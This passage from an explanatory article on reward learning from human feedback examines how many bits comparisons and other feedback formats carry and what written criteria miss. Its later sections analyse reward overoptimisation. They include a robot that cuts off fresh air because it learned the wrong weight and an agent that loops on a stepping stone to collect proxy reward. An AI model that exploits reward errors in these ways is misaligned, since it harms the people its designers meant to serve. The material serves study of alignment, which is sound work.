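| Labels only, all 60,000 pairs | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Reward for agreeing with the critiques, those 12,000 pairs only | 65.9% | 66.6% |
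| Similarity reward of Wang and colleagues, all pairs | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Checklists of Li and colleagues, all pairs | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitation again does worse than labels alone, although here it also had fewer pairs to learn from. In the fourth row, training on 12,000 explained comparisons worked about as well as training on 60,000 unexplained ones for the smaller model, and nearly as well for the larger. A critique might be as useful as several labels, but the 12,000 pairs could also be better data. The table has no model trained on only the labels from those pairs, so it can't separate the two explanations.

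Checklists improved on labels alone by about three points, but nearly all of this gain depended on applying them to pairs without human critiques. When the researchers used checklists only for the 12,000 pairs with critiques, and labels alone for the rest, the larger model averaged 67.4%, the same as with labels alone for every pair. Explanations therefore seem most useful when a learner can extract a general criterion from them and apply it to other comparisons.

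Some of the gain may come from the judgement of Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger language model, rather than from the raters. Li and colleagues used it to turn the human critiques into example checklists and to mark critiques against them. Accuracy rose as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000, but Qwen3.7-Max's contribution grew at the same time.

### What written criteria leave out

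Even honest raters may be unable to put everything they respond to into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields and defined 42 prediction tasks. The judgements were all made for other purposes and include votes for jokes, book deals, prizes for research papers and decisions to accept software changes.

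For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the judgements. The first used only computer programs, which can check, for example, whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass. The second added written criteria for a language model to apply, such as whether a story reads smoothly aloud. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, which also received the scores from the criteria. The articulability gap is the part of a shared preference that the trained model predicts but the programs and criteria do not. As a share of what the trained model predicts, it is

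$$1-\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{trained}}-0.5},$$

where 0.5 is the AUC of guessing.

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reach an AUC of 0.665 and the trained model 0.792, so the criteria account for 57% of the predictable preference, leaving a gap of 43%. The gap is larger in bits. The criteria provide about 0.06 bits per judgement and the trained model about 0.20, by the same rough conversion as for Movva and colleagues' features. But some of the trained model's lead comes from accidental cues. Correcting for all the cues the researchers found lowered its AUC by about 0.05, which would reduce the 43% gap to about a third.

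Criteria account for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These are averages for whole fields, and single tasks have gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in code. Humour was easier to put into words than the researchers had expected. Criteria such as whether a joke misleads the reader before the punchline captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on a Reddit jokes forum.

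Spangher and colleagues might not have found the right criteria. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend pointed to a limit of about 0.668. Across all tasks, they estimate that ideal wording would add at most 0.05 and an ideal language model as judge at most 0.031. Those amounts could matter in a task with a small gap, but they report that the criteria would still fall short of the trained model in every case.

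The gap doesn't directly measure what people are unable to say, because nobody asked the voters and editors for their reasons, and the criteria had to work for a language model. When two people read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as an unusual idea or a surprise at the end. The difficulty was describing these qualities precisely enough for a language model to recognise them.

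Precise rules don't always produce consistent judgements among people either. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

Written criteria missed the smallest share of predictable preference where experts picked a few winners and the largest where many people voted. In peer review, criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Preference datasets that pool thousands of visitors' choices resemble the voting tasks, so written criteria may miss more of what those visitors want than of what a small expert panel wants.

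The missing part affects which texts a system selects. When the trained model and the criteria selected different research papers from the same group, the model's choice was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's choice. The ratio was smaller in other tasks, such as 1.5 to 1 for stories.

Spangher and colleagues also tested what happens when a system selects for stated criteria. For each of many prompts, they generated 18 texts with language models, added texts by people, and ranked them all by the criteria and by the trained model. The text the trained model ranked first stood on average at the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the text the criteria ranked first stood only at the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore loses more of the unstated preference than choosing by the trained model loses of the stated one.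 For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene full of dialogue, with rising tension and a clear payoff, while the trained model ranked first a quiet first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice.

Part of this asymmetry is built in, because information passes only from the criteria's scores to the trained model. Nobody judged the generated texts, so the experiment shows how the two rankings differ but not which one readers would prefer. The researchers also didn't train a policy on either ranking. Still, the result gives developers a reason to keep collecting plain comparisons even when raters are willing to explain their choices, because a choice can reflect a quality the rater can't put into words.

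## Do other kinds of feedback carry more information?

A rater who can't explain a choice may still be able to grade an answer, rank several, rewrite one, or stop a robot before it does damage. Most of these formats offer more than two possible replies, so each reply can carry more than one bit. With n possible replies, each can carry at most log₂n bits on average. The last three rows of the table assume a robot that takes ten steps, with four possible moves at each.

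| Feedback | Possible replies | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 2 | 1 |
| Rating one answer from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Ranking four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| Stopping the robot at some point, or letting it finish | 11 | 3.5 |
| Correcting at most one of the robot's moves | 31 | 5.0 |
| Demonstrating the whole path | 1,048,576 | 20 |

A ranking of four answers determines all six pairwise comparisons but carries less than six bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. If a rater ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

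These ceilings are a poor guide to what a learner gains. Suppose all five grades are equally common, and a rater gives the right grade half the time and a neighbouring grade otherwise. The rating then carries about 1.0 bits instead of 2.3. Raters also differ in strictness, which makes ratings noisier still but cancels out in a comparison because the same person judges both answers.

Even more of the information in a demonstration is unrelated to values. An expert's 100-word answer contains hundreds of bits, but most of them describe phrasing, because another expert with the same values would have used quite different words.

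The effort of giving feedback also matters. In one experiment in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people gave feedback either on a scale or through comparisons with an "about equal" option. They found the comparisons slightly but consistently easier, and the quality of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly between the two. However, the work's overall results favour the scale.

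### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put all these formats into one formula. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C, where the person is more likely to choose options that lead to higher reward:

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

The function ψ translates an option into robot behaviour. For example, it translates pressing the off switch into "do what you have done so far, then stand still". The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

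What the learner can infer depends on the rejected options as much as on the chosen one. In an example from the paper, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and the learner has to find the weights on going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. That choice rules out rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the weight on reaching the goal.

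If the person demonstrates the rug-avoiding path instead, they reject every other path the robot could have taken. Some of those paths never reach the goal and some touch the rug, so the learner can also infer that reaching the goal is good and dirtying the rug is bad. A correction falls in between. The person adjusts a path that already ends at the goal, so the correction can't show whether reaching it matters.

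The same reasoning applies to behaviour that nobody intended as feedback. If a carpet on the shortest route is spotless, people have probably been walking around it. When users can choose how to respond, the kind of feedback they choose is also evidence, since someone who hits the off switch has decided against a gentle correction.

However, the learner has to guess which options the person considered. An expert may leave a drug out of an answer because it would be dangerous, or because the expert has never heard of it. A learner that assumes the expert considered every possible answer will treat both omissions as rejections.

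### Comparisons or demonstrations?

In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful once the learner had a rough estimate of the reward. This supports the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

But the recipe isn't always right. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated people navigating a grid of coloured tiles and varied β, keeping it equal across formats. Demonstrations carried more information than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when people were unreliable.

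They explain the reversal with a simplified model. A person cares about one of N attributes and either likes or dislikes it. Each attribute has one extreme option on each side and K mild ones. An unreliable person who can choose freely will often pick a mild option, which reveals little. A comparison can offer only the two extremes, so the person's choice reveals more.

Suppose options differ in one attribute, with rewards of ±2 for the two extremes and ±1 for ten mild options on each side. At β = 0.5, a comparison of the two extremes gives 0.47 bits, while a free choice among all 22 options gives only 0.20. With many attributes, the free choice can give more information, because a comparison usually involves an attribute the person doesn't care about. If the person cares about only one of N attributes and never errs, a comparison gives 1/N bits and a free choice gives log₂(2N). For 100 attributes,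 that is 0.01 bits for the comparison and 7.6 for the free choice.

Demonstrations therefore become more useful relative to comparisons as the number of dimensions grows, and less useful as people become less reliable. This means the developer needs a good estimate of reliability. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating reliability (β) does much more harm than underestimating it, because the learner treats mistakes as firm preferences. In a study of seven people, where demonstrations were made deliberately awkward to give, measuring each person's reliability in advance improved what the system learned. It helped most when the system also chose which type of feedback to request.

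Proofs from July 2026 seem to settle this question in favour of comparisons. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who never errs and can give unlimited feedback of one kind. They prove that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or stop signals do, except in degenerate cases where the formats impose the same constraints.

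Without errors, a demonstration shows that the demonstrated path is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. Each of those judgments is also a possible comparison, so a complete set of comparisons reveals everything the demonstrations could. It also reveals the order of the paths that are not the best, which demonstrations never show.

The result depends on letting the teacher compare any two paths, even ones with different starting points. With corrections, as the paper defines them, the teacher can compare any two paths that share a start. Chatbot raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, which is equivalent to sharing a start. Under that restriction, comparisons lose their proven advantage over corrections, though they can still reveal more than demonstrations do about how mediocre answers rank.

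Unlimited feedback is also an unrealistic assumption. In a small grid with two attributes, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback. After 15 to 20 pieces, comparisons narrowed them about as much, but corrections and stop signals still left much wider ranges.

### Mixing formats under a fixed budget

If the formats have different weaknesses, combining them might work better than choosing one. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together. The system uses a separate formula for each format to calculate how likely the feedback is under a given reward, so nobody has to set the formats' weights by hand.

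In the main experiment, using all four formats gave the best or nearly the best results in four of six simulated tasks. But each format added its own data, so the full combination also had the most feedback. The researchers therefore ran a second test that gave every combination the same total of 64 pieces of feedback, or 256 for the Lunar Lander game. They tuned the split between formats and capped the number of demonstrations. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

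| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70 | 61 | 65 | 15 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 | 56 | 46 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 101 | 112 |

On the other two tasks, nearly everything scored close to 100. Many of the grid scores have standard errors of around 10 points, so small differences mean little. Still, comparisons alone beat the full mixture on two of the three grids, and the best pair of formats beat it on all three. On the grid with a trap, the best pair was comparisons and ratings, which scored 76. Splitting a small budget four ways seems to leave too little of each format.

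Mixing did protect against unreliable feedback. With the larger allotments, the researchers made one format at a time much noisier than the system assumed. Noisy comparisons, ratings or stop signals lowered the full mixture's score on the grids by at most 10%. A noisy demonstration lowered it by 23% to 62%, perhaps because each grid had only one demonstration. All the feedback in these experiments was simulated, so the results show how the formats combine when the assumed formulas are roughly right. Feedback from real people may not fit those formulas.

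### Choosing better questions

A developer can also get more information from each comparison by choosing the pairs more carefully. A label carries close to one bit when the learner can't predict the answer but the rater can give it reliably, for example when A is equally likely to be much better or much worse than B, based on the learner's training so far. Near-ties are just as hard to predict, but raters' votes on them are mostly noise.

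How much choosing the pairs helps depends on where raters make their mistakes. By the counting bound, finding 100 weights to within 0.01 radians takes about 660 bits. If raters were right 84% of the time however close the pair, well-chosen labels could carry 0.36 bits each, and about 1,800 might be enough. But Bradley–Terry raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which are the ones a well-informed learner needs labeled. With these raters, ideal selection among pairs with equally large differences would only reduce the earlier 5d/n rule to 4d/n, and the same precision would still take 4 million labels.

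Selecting pairs carefully helps more with attributes that random pairs rarely test. In the earlier example, only four of the 10,000 pairs differed in honesty, and the honesty weight had a standard error of 1. If the developer used 1,000 of those labels on close pairs that differ in honesty, the standard error would fall to about 0.06.

Larian and colleagues saw this effect in a game where a robot has to avoid lava. Randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether the robot touched the lava, so the learner got more information from stop signals, which people give just before the robot goes in, than from comparisons. But the choice of questions mattered more than the format. When an algorithm picked the layouts and questions to cover as many distinct constraints as possible, every format led to nearly perfect behaviour on new layouts.

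With real users, the effect looks smaller. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, questions chosen for their expected information were 1.95 times as likely as random ones to lead to the better-rated result, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) adapt a chess tournament format to choose which items people compare. Their method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs. In each later round, it pairs the items whose result is hardest to predict, using the factor p(1 − p) from the Fisher information formula, where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. In simulations with 100 items, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual approach of random pairs and a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to outperform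 it.

That is a sevenfold reduction, but the task suits the method. Each item has a single hidden score, and the same 100 items are compared repeatedly, so the method can rank them as a tournament ranks players. A reward model, however, has to judge answers that nobody has compared before. The method also needs the results of each round of votes before it can choose the next pairs.

Normally a model writes each answer in a pair independently. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead had it write answers as a branching tree, so that many share a beginning and then diverge. They collected about 20,000 comparisons of each type for each of three tasks, with GPT-4 standing in for human raters, and used the resulting reward models to train policies. GPT-4 preferred the policy from the tree-structured data to the one from independent answers 74% of the time in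 general conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising dialogues, or 65% on average.

Each label still carries at most one bit. One plausible reason for the improvement is that when two answers share their first half, the choice can only be about the second half, so the learner has fewer possible explanations to tell apart. Raters also have less to read. Without the shared beginnings, answers were 21% shorter on average, though summaries were no shorter. The paper's theory predicts that trees do better when tasks are diverse and labels are scarce, and worse when the reward model can already infer the reward of one answer very precisely from that of a similar one. Since GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged the results, it isn't clear how large the gain would be with people.

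### Informative questions are often hard

The questions that teach a learner the most may be unpleasant for raters to answer. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a study of what makes choices difficult, proposes that for a given difference in value, two options are easier to compare when their features are more similar. The easiest case is when one option is better in every respect, but that choice reveals little about how the rater weighs one feature against another. Choosing between a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one reveals more, but it is also harder.

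*Comparing Comparisons*, a workshop paper, describes a way to get information from this difficulty. A rater sees two pairs, says which is easier to compare, and then judges only that pair. The two answers can carry up to two bits, and the first gives a clue about the strength of preference, since a large gap in reward usually makes a pair easier to compare. This inference can fail because an easy choice isn't always important, as the spelling example showed.

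### Response times

How long raters take to choose also reveals something about their preferences, and a website can record this with no extra effort. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that experiments often have the necessary time stamps even when they weren't designed to study response times. In the paper's own test, response times helped predict people's choices between payoffs at different times.

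The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a running total of evidence. The total drifts towards the better option, with random variation, until it reaches a threshold on one side. A bigger difference in reward makes the total drift faster, so decisions tend to be quicker. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), response times often correlate with the reward differences that models learn from choices alone, as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

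Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build a learning method on a simple version of the model. With the threshold set to 1, a reward difference r gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}},\qquad E[T]=\frac{\tanh r}{r},$$

where E[T] is the average decision time. At r = 3, the rater picks A 99.8% of the time and takes 0.33 units of time on average. At r = 6, the rater picks A practically always and takes 0.17 units. Telling these two cases apart from choices would take hundreds of votes at least, but the decision time halves.

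Sawarni and colleagues prove that with a linear reward, the error in learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. They tested the method on a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images, with an existing reward model in place of a human rater. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than learning from choices alone, but the response times were simulated with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes.

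Real response times would be noisier for chatbot answers. The formula covers only the time spent deciding, but a rater who takes three minutes may have had more to read. A quick decision can also mean that the rater didn't check the answers. Response times did help in the tilted-bar experiment, but people there had very little to read.

### What better questions can't reveal

Neither clever selection nor a richer format helps with a difference that the rater doesn't notice. The rater's choice can even mislead a learner that assumes the rater was careful. In the earlier example of the wrong dose buried in a table, the inattentive rater picks the worse answer 45% of the time, so a learner that uses the correct β = 0.05 barely updates on that choice. A learner that assumes β = 1 assigns the choice a probability of only 2%, and so treats it as strong evidence against the true reward.

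Like comparisons, every other kind of feedback fails to reveal the weight of an attribute that never varies. Larian and colleagues prove this for robots in a fixed environment. If no two possible paths differ in some attribute, even unlimited feedback of all four kinds cannot determine its weight, and the robot can learn it only in a different environment.

One advantage of open-ended formats over comparisons here is that the person can add an option the developer never thought to include. Someone who sees a household robot's plan to cut the heating bill by closing the vents could change it to leave them open. But that person would have to realize, while reading a plan about insulation, that closed vents could trap fumes.

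## What happens to the undetermined dimensions under strong optimisation?

A household robot's reward model may give fresh air the wrong weight without anyone noticing, because the plans that raters compared all provided about the same amount of it. How much this matters depends on how far the robot can depart from those plans.

### When small errors stay small

Suppose an optimiser can move an outcome a distance R in any direction in the space of attributes. Moving straight along the true weights w gains the most, R|w|. If it follows learned weights at an angle θ to w, it gains

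$$R\,|w|\cos\theta,$$

which is a share cos θ of the best possible value. At θ = 0.1 radians the share is 99.5%. At 0.157, the looser standard used earlier, it is 98.8%, and even at 0.5 it is 88%. R has no effect on the share, so a stronger optimiser does better by both the learned and the true reward.

An imperfect reward therefore need not lead to bad results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant and so ranks every answer correctly. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

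The cosine rule assumes that every attribute has the same range. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent for which the ranges differ. The agent earns a large reward M for reaching a final goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward also gives M/20 for standing on a stepping stone to that goal, it is only 0.05 radians from the true reward, by a rough calculation. But the agent can collect M/20 at every step by staying on the stepping stone, which is more than it would average per step by reaching the goal, so it never reaches the goal.

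### When errors grow with the range of options

For the robot, let the attribute be the amount of fresh air a plan lets in, with a true weight of 0.1. In the comparisons, the two plans differ by only 0.1 units of air. By the Fisher formula, each label gives at most

$$0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$$

units of information about the weight. Even if all 40,000 labels are about such pairs, they add up to 100 units, which gives a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. That is as large as the weight itself.

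Suppose the learned weight is −0.02. The probability of an estimate this low or lower is about 12%, so this is not exceptionally bad luck. More comparisons of the same kind would do little to reveal the error, because with everything else equal, raters would choose the airier plan 50.25% of the time and the learned reward predicts 49.95%.

But the robot can change the airflow by 100 units, a thousand times the largest change raters saw. The learned weight on airflow is negative, so the robot cuts the airflow by 100 units. The learned reward rises by 0.02 × 100 = 2, while the true value falls by 0.1 × 100 = 10.

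The same number of labels could easily have prevented this if the pairs had been more informative. About 500 comparisons between plans that differ by 10 units of air would reduce the standard error to 0.01.

When the standard error of an estimated weight is as large as the true weight, the estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. If this were true of a hundred independent attributes, the optimiser would push about 84 the right way and 16 the wrong way, and would still get 68% of the best possible total. That is reassuring only if gains on some attributes can make up for losses on others, and no gains elsewhere would make up for losing breathable air.

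### Attributes missing from the reward

If fresh air never varies in the comparisons, its weight depends entirely on the learner's prior and may be zero. If it is zero, the robot has no reason to remove the air for its own sake, but it may still do so to save heat.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot whose reward includes only some of the attributes people care about. People want more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes.

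Driving the undetermined dimensions to their minimum may be tolerable. In their example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss stops there because pushing well-being below zero wouldn't free any more resources.

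The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute left out of the reward must be able to fall far enough. If both requirements are met, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level, whichever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with a few technical conditions, are enough to meet the first requirement.

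The theorem covers attributes that the reward omits. Giving an attribute too little weight can be much safer than leaving it out. Suppose ten equally important attributes share a fixed budget, and the benefit from each grows with the logarithm of its share. Halving one attribute's weight does as much harm as cutting the budget by 2%, and making the weight a hundred times too small does as much harm as a 30% cut. The loss becomes unlimited only when the weight is zero. A rough positive weight from pretraining could therefore prevent the worst outcome, provided returns diminish in this way.

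Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the robot keeps constant all the attributes its reward leaves out, every increase in reward can be a true gain, but somebody has to work out how to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. An off switch guarantees very little by itself, since in the worst case the robot does serious damage before anyone can press it.

Regular updates to the reward work better. They guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and always has a reward that covers what people care about most at that moment. If unmentioned attributes are also protected, the updates lead to the best possible state, even if each reward mentions only two attributes. So a series of very incomplete rewards can be enough, as long as people notice what is changing.

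### A lower bound in bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a fixed reward needs before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their bound is

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,v_0).$$

Here I is the information that the learned reward contains about the true one, v is the performance that counts as safe, and v₀ is roughly the performance the agent would achieve by maximising an unrelated reward. D measures how different two coins are if their probabilities of heads are v and v₀, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

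With v = 0.5 and v₀ = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 6 to 15 million labels at the earlier rates. D is multiplied by 1/p because the agent usually can't reach any given safe outcome, so the reward has to identify many of them. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest the reward would need millions or billions of terabytes in total.

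The bound assumes that a learner can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another, so a learner that knows one blackout is bad would have to find out separately about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that p stays just as small if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. But a capable robot can nearly always reach some outcome in a group as broad as "everyone in the house is alive". For such groups p is close to 1, and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against rewards that specify the value of each outcome separately, but a much weaker one against rewards that generalise.

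Limited optimisation can provably be useful with very little information. Under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits of information, optimising some learned reward to some level does better than a policy that knows nothing about the environment or people's values.

### How far to optimise

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

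$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2qM)\}},$$

where s is the spread of true rewards among answers, M is the number of comparisons and q is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit.

An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The highest true reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M. With q = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit by only about 37%. The experiment measured average reward on ordinary prompts, so it provides little evidence about rare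 disasters.

Developers usually limit K with a penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't repair the reward.

The penalty can also be too small to stop a policy from exploiting rare answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose a policy gives a 1% probability to an answer that the starting model would produce once in a billion attempts. This adds only about 0.22 bits of divergence. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average learned reward rises by 10. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that when learned rewards had many extreme values, the true reward at first rose with the learned reward and then fell. A penalty based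 on Rényi divergence, which is larger for such concentrated departures from the starting model, kept the two rewards more closely linked.

### Caution and new comparisons

A cautious robot could account for its uncertainty by subtracting one standard error from every prediction. It predicts a gain of 2 from cutting the airflow by 100 units, but the standard error of that prediction is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The plan therefore scores −8, and the robot leaves the vents alone. It also misses the 10 points it could have gained by letting in more air.

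This depends on an accurate estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Developers often estimate it by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ, but this misses mistakes that the models share from pretraining.

New comparisons can correct the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists the need to collect comparisons on outputs from the model being trained as one of two main challenges with preference data. Once the robot starts proposing plans that change the airflow by 10 units, raters see the pairs that reveal the weight on airflow.

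*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process on small language models, again with a larger reward model in place of raters. In the first round, strong optimisation drove the true score below zero, but in later rounds the score stayed positive. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. It was also best to restart the policy from the original model each round, because over-optimised policies were hard to correct. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

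Wolf and colleagues also tried the cautious approach of using the lowest score from any round's reward model. It helped more with larger reward models, but didn't beat simply pooling the data.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that a model can remain significantly worse than it could be, even with unlimited, error-free new comparisons of its current outputs. New comparisons also help only if someone asks raters about a plan before the robot carries it out and the raters notice the closed vents.

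### Why more queries add no information

During training, a policy may ask the reward model for millions of scores. None of them adds information about people, because the reward model learned everything it contains from its training data. The data-processing inequality states this as

$$I(\text{values};\text{scores}) \le I(\text{values};\text{reward model}) \le I(\text{values};\text{training data}).$$

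The training data here include the pretraining text and the labels. If neither contains information about how much weight to give fresh air, producing more scores won't add any, even if there are a billion of them.

This makes it puzzling that training through a reward model often works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods give the same result under idealised assumptions. They find most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A learner can use the comparisons to learn a simple way of judging answers, then use computation to search for answers that score well. The search makes existing information easier to use, but it adds no information about how raters would have judged a plan they never saw.

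### How many bits reach the policy?

How much a policy learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning is also disputed. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman, puts it at roughly one bit, because in the usual methods the policy receives one score for each whole answer, and only that score depends on the unknown reward. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so by this estimate it could learn at most about 320,000 bits. Training 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own, as this estimate would suggest.

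Schulman notes that the figure is an upper limit for one family of methods. A model that never succeeds gets the same score every time and learns nothing.

In an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord treats the low rate of information as a serious weakness. He estimates that reinforcement learning on long tasks provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. He suggests that such training still succeeds because it develops narrow skills in depth, and he expects it to be worse at producing broad abilities.

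One reply is that most of the bits in pretraining concern wording and other details that don't affect success at a task. If a model can nearly do the task already, a few bits directly about success can improve its performance a lot, but it couldn't learn a language from scratch with so few.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide evidence that the starting model affects the result of training. They rewarded answers to arithmetic problems at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. One partly trained model still went from 13.5% to 80% accuracy in its best run, though the average gain over 16 such runs was 4.5 percentage points. An earlier version of the same model, trained on identical answers and rewards, never got above 9.5%.

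Random rewards can bring out a skill because the standard of success is already fixed. Values are different because a pretrained model can imitate both considerate and callous characters, so some signal has to indicate which kind people want.

The amount of new information also depends on where the score comes from. A program that checks a proof supplies new information each time it runs, because nobody knew beforehand whether that attempt was correct. A fixed reward model's scores can only reflect what it learned from its data. The low rate of information per attempt is therefore probably not the main constraint on learning values. At one bit each, 320,000 attempts could carry 320,000 bits, more than 20 times the 6,000 to 15,000 bits in the Chatbot Arena votes.

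A low rate also doesn't prevent optimisation from exploiting the reward model's errors. Picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers takes only 13 bits, but that may be enough to find an answer the model badly overrates.
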